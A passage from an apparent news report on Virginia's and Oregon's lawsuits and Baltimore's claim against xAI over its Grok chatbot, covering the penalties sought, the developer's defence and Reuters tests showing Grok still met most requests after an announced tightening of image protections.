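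Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, an order against further violations and the surrender of any profits from them. Oregon's requests are similar. Baltimore made a related claim earlier in the year, alleging that xAI broke the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant (GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*).

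Grok's developer, now called SpaceXSI, told the states that it had promptly tightened protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It may also argue that its January announcement promised less than Virginia claims. A *San Mateo Daily Journal* story from that week described the new limit on revealing clothing as applying only where such images were illegal. A court would have to compare the announcement's exact wording with what Grok did afterward. Reuters reporters began testing Grok on the day of the announcement, and it still complied with most of their requests.
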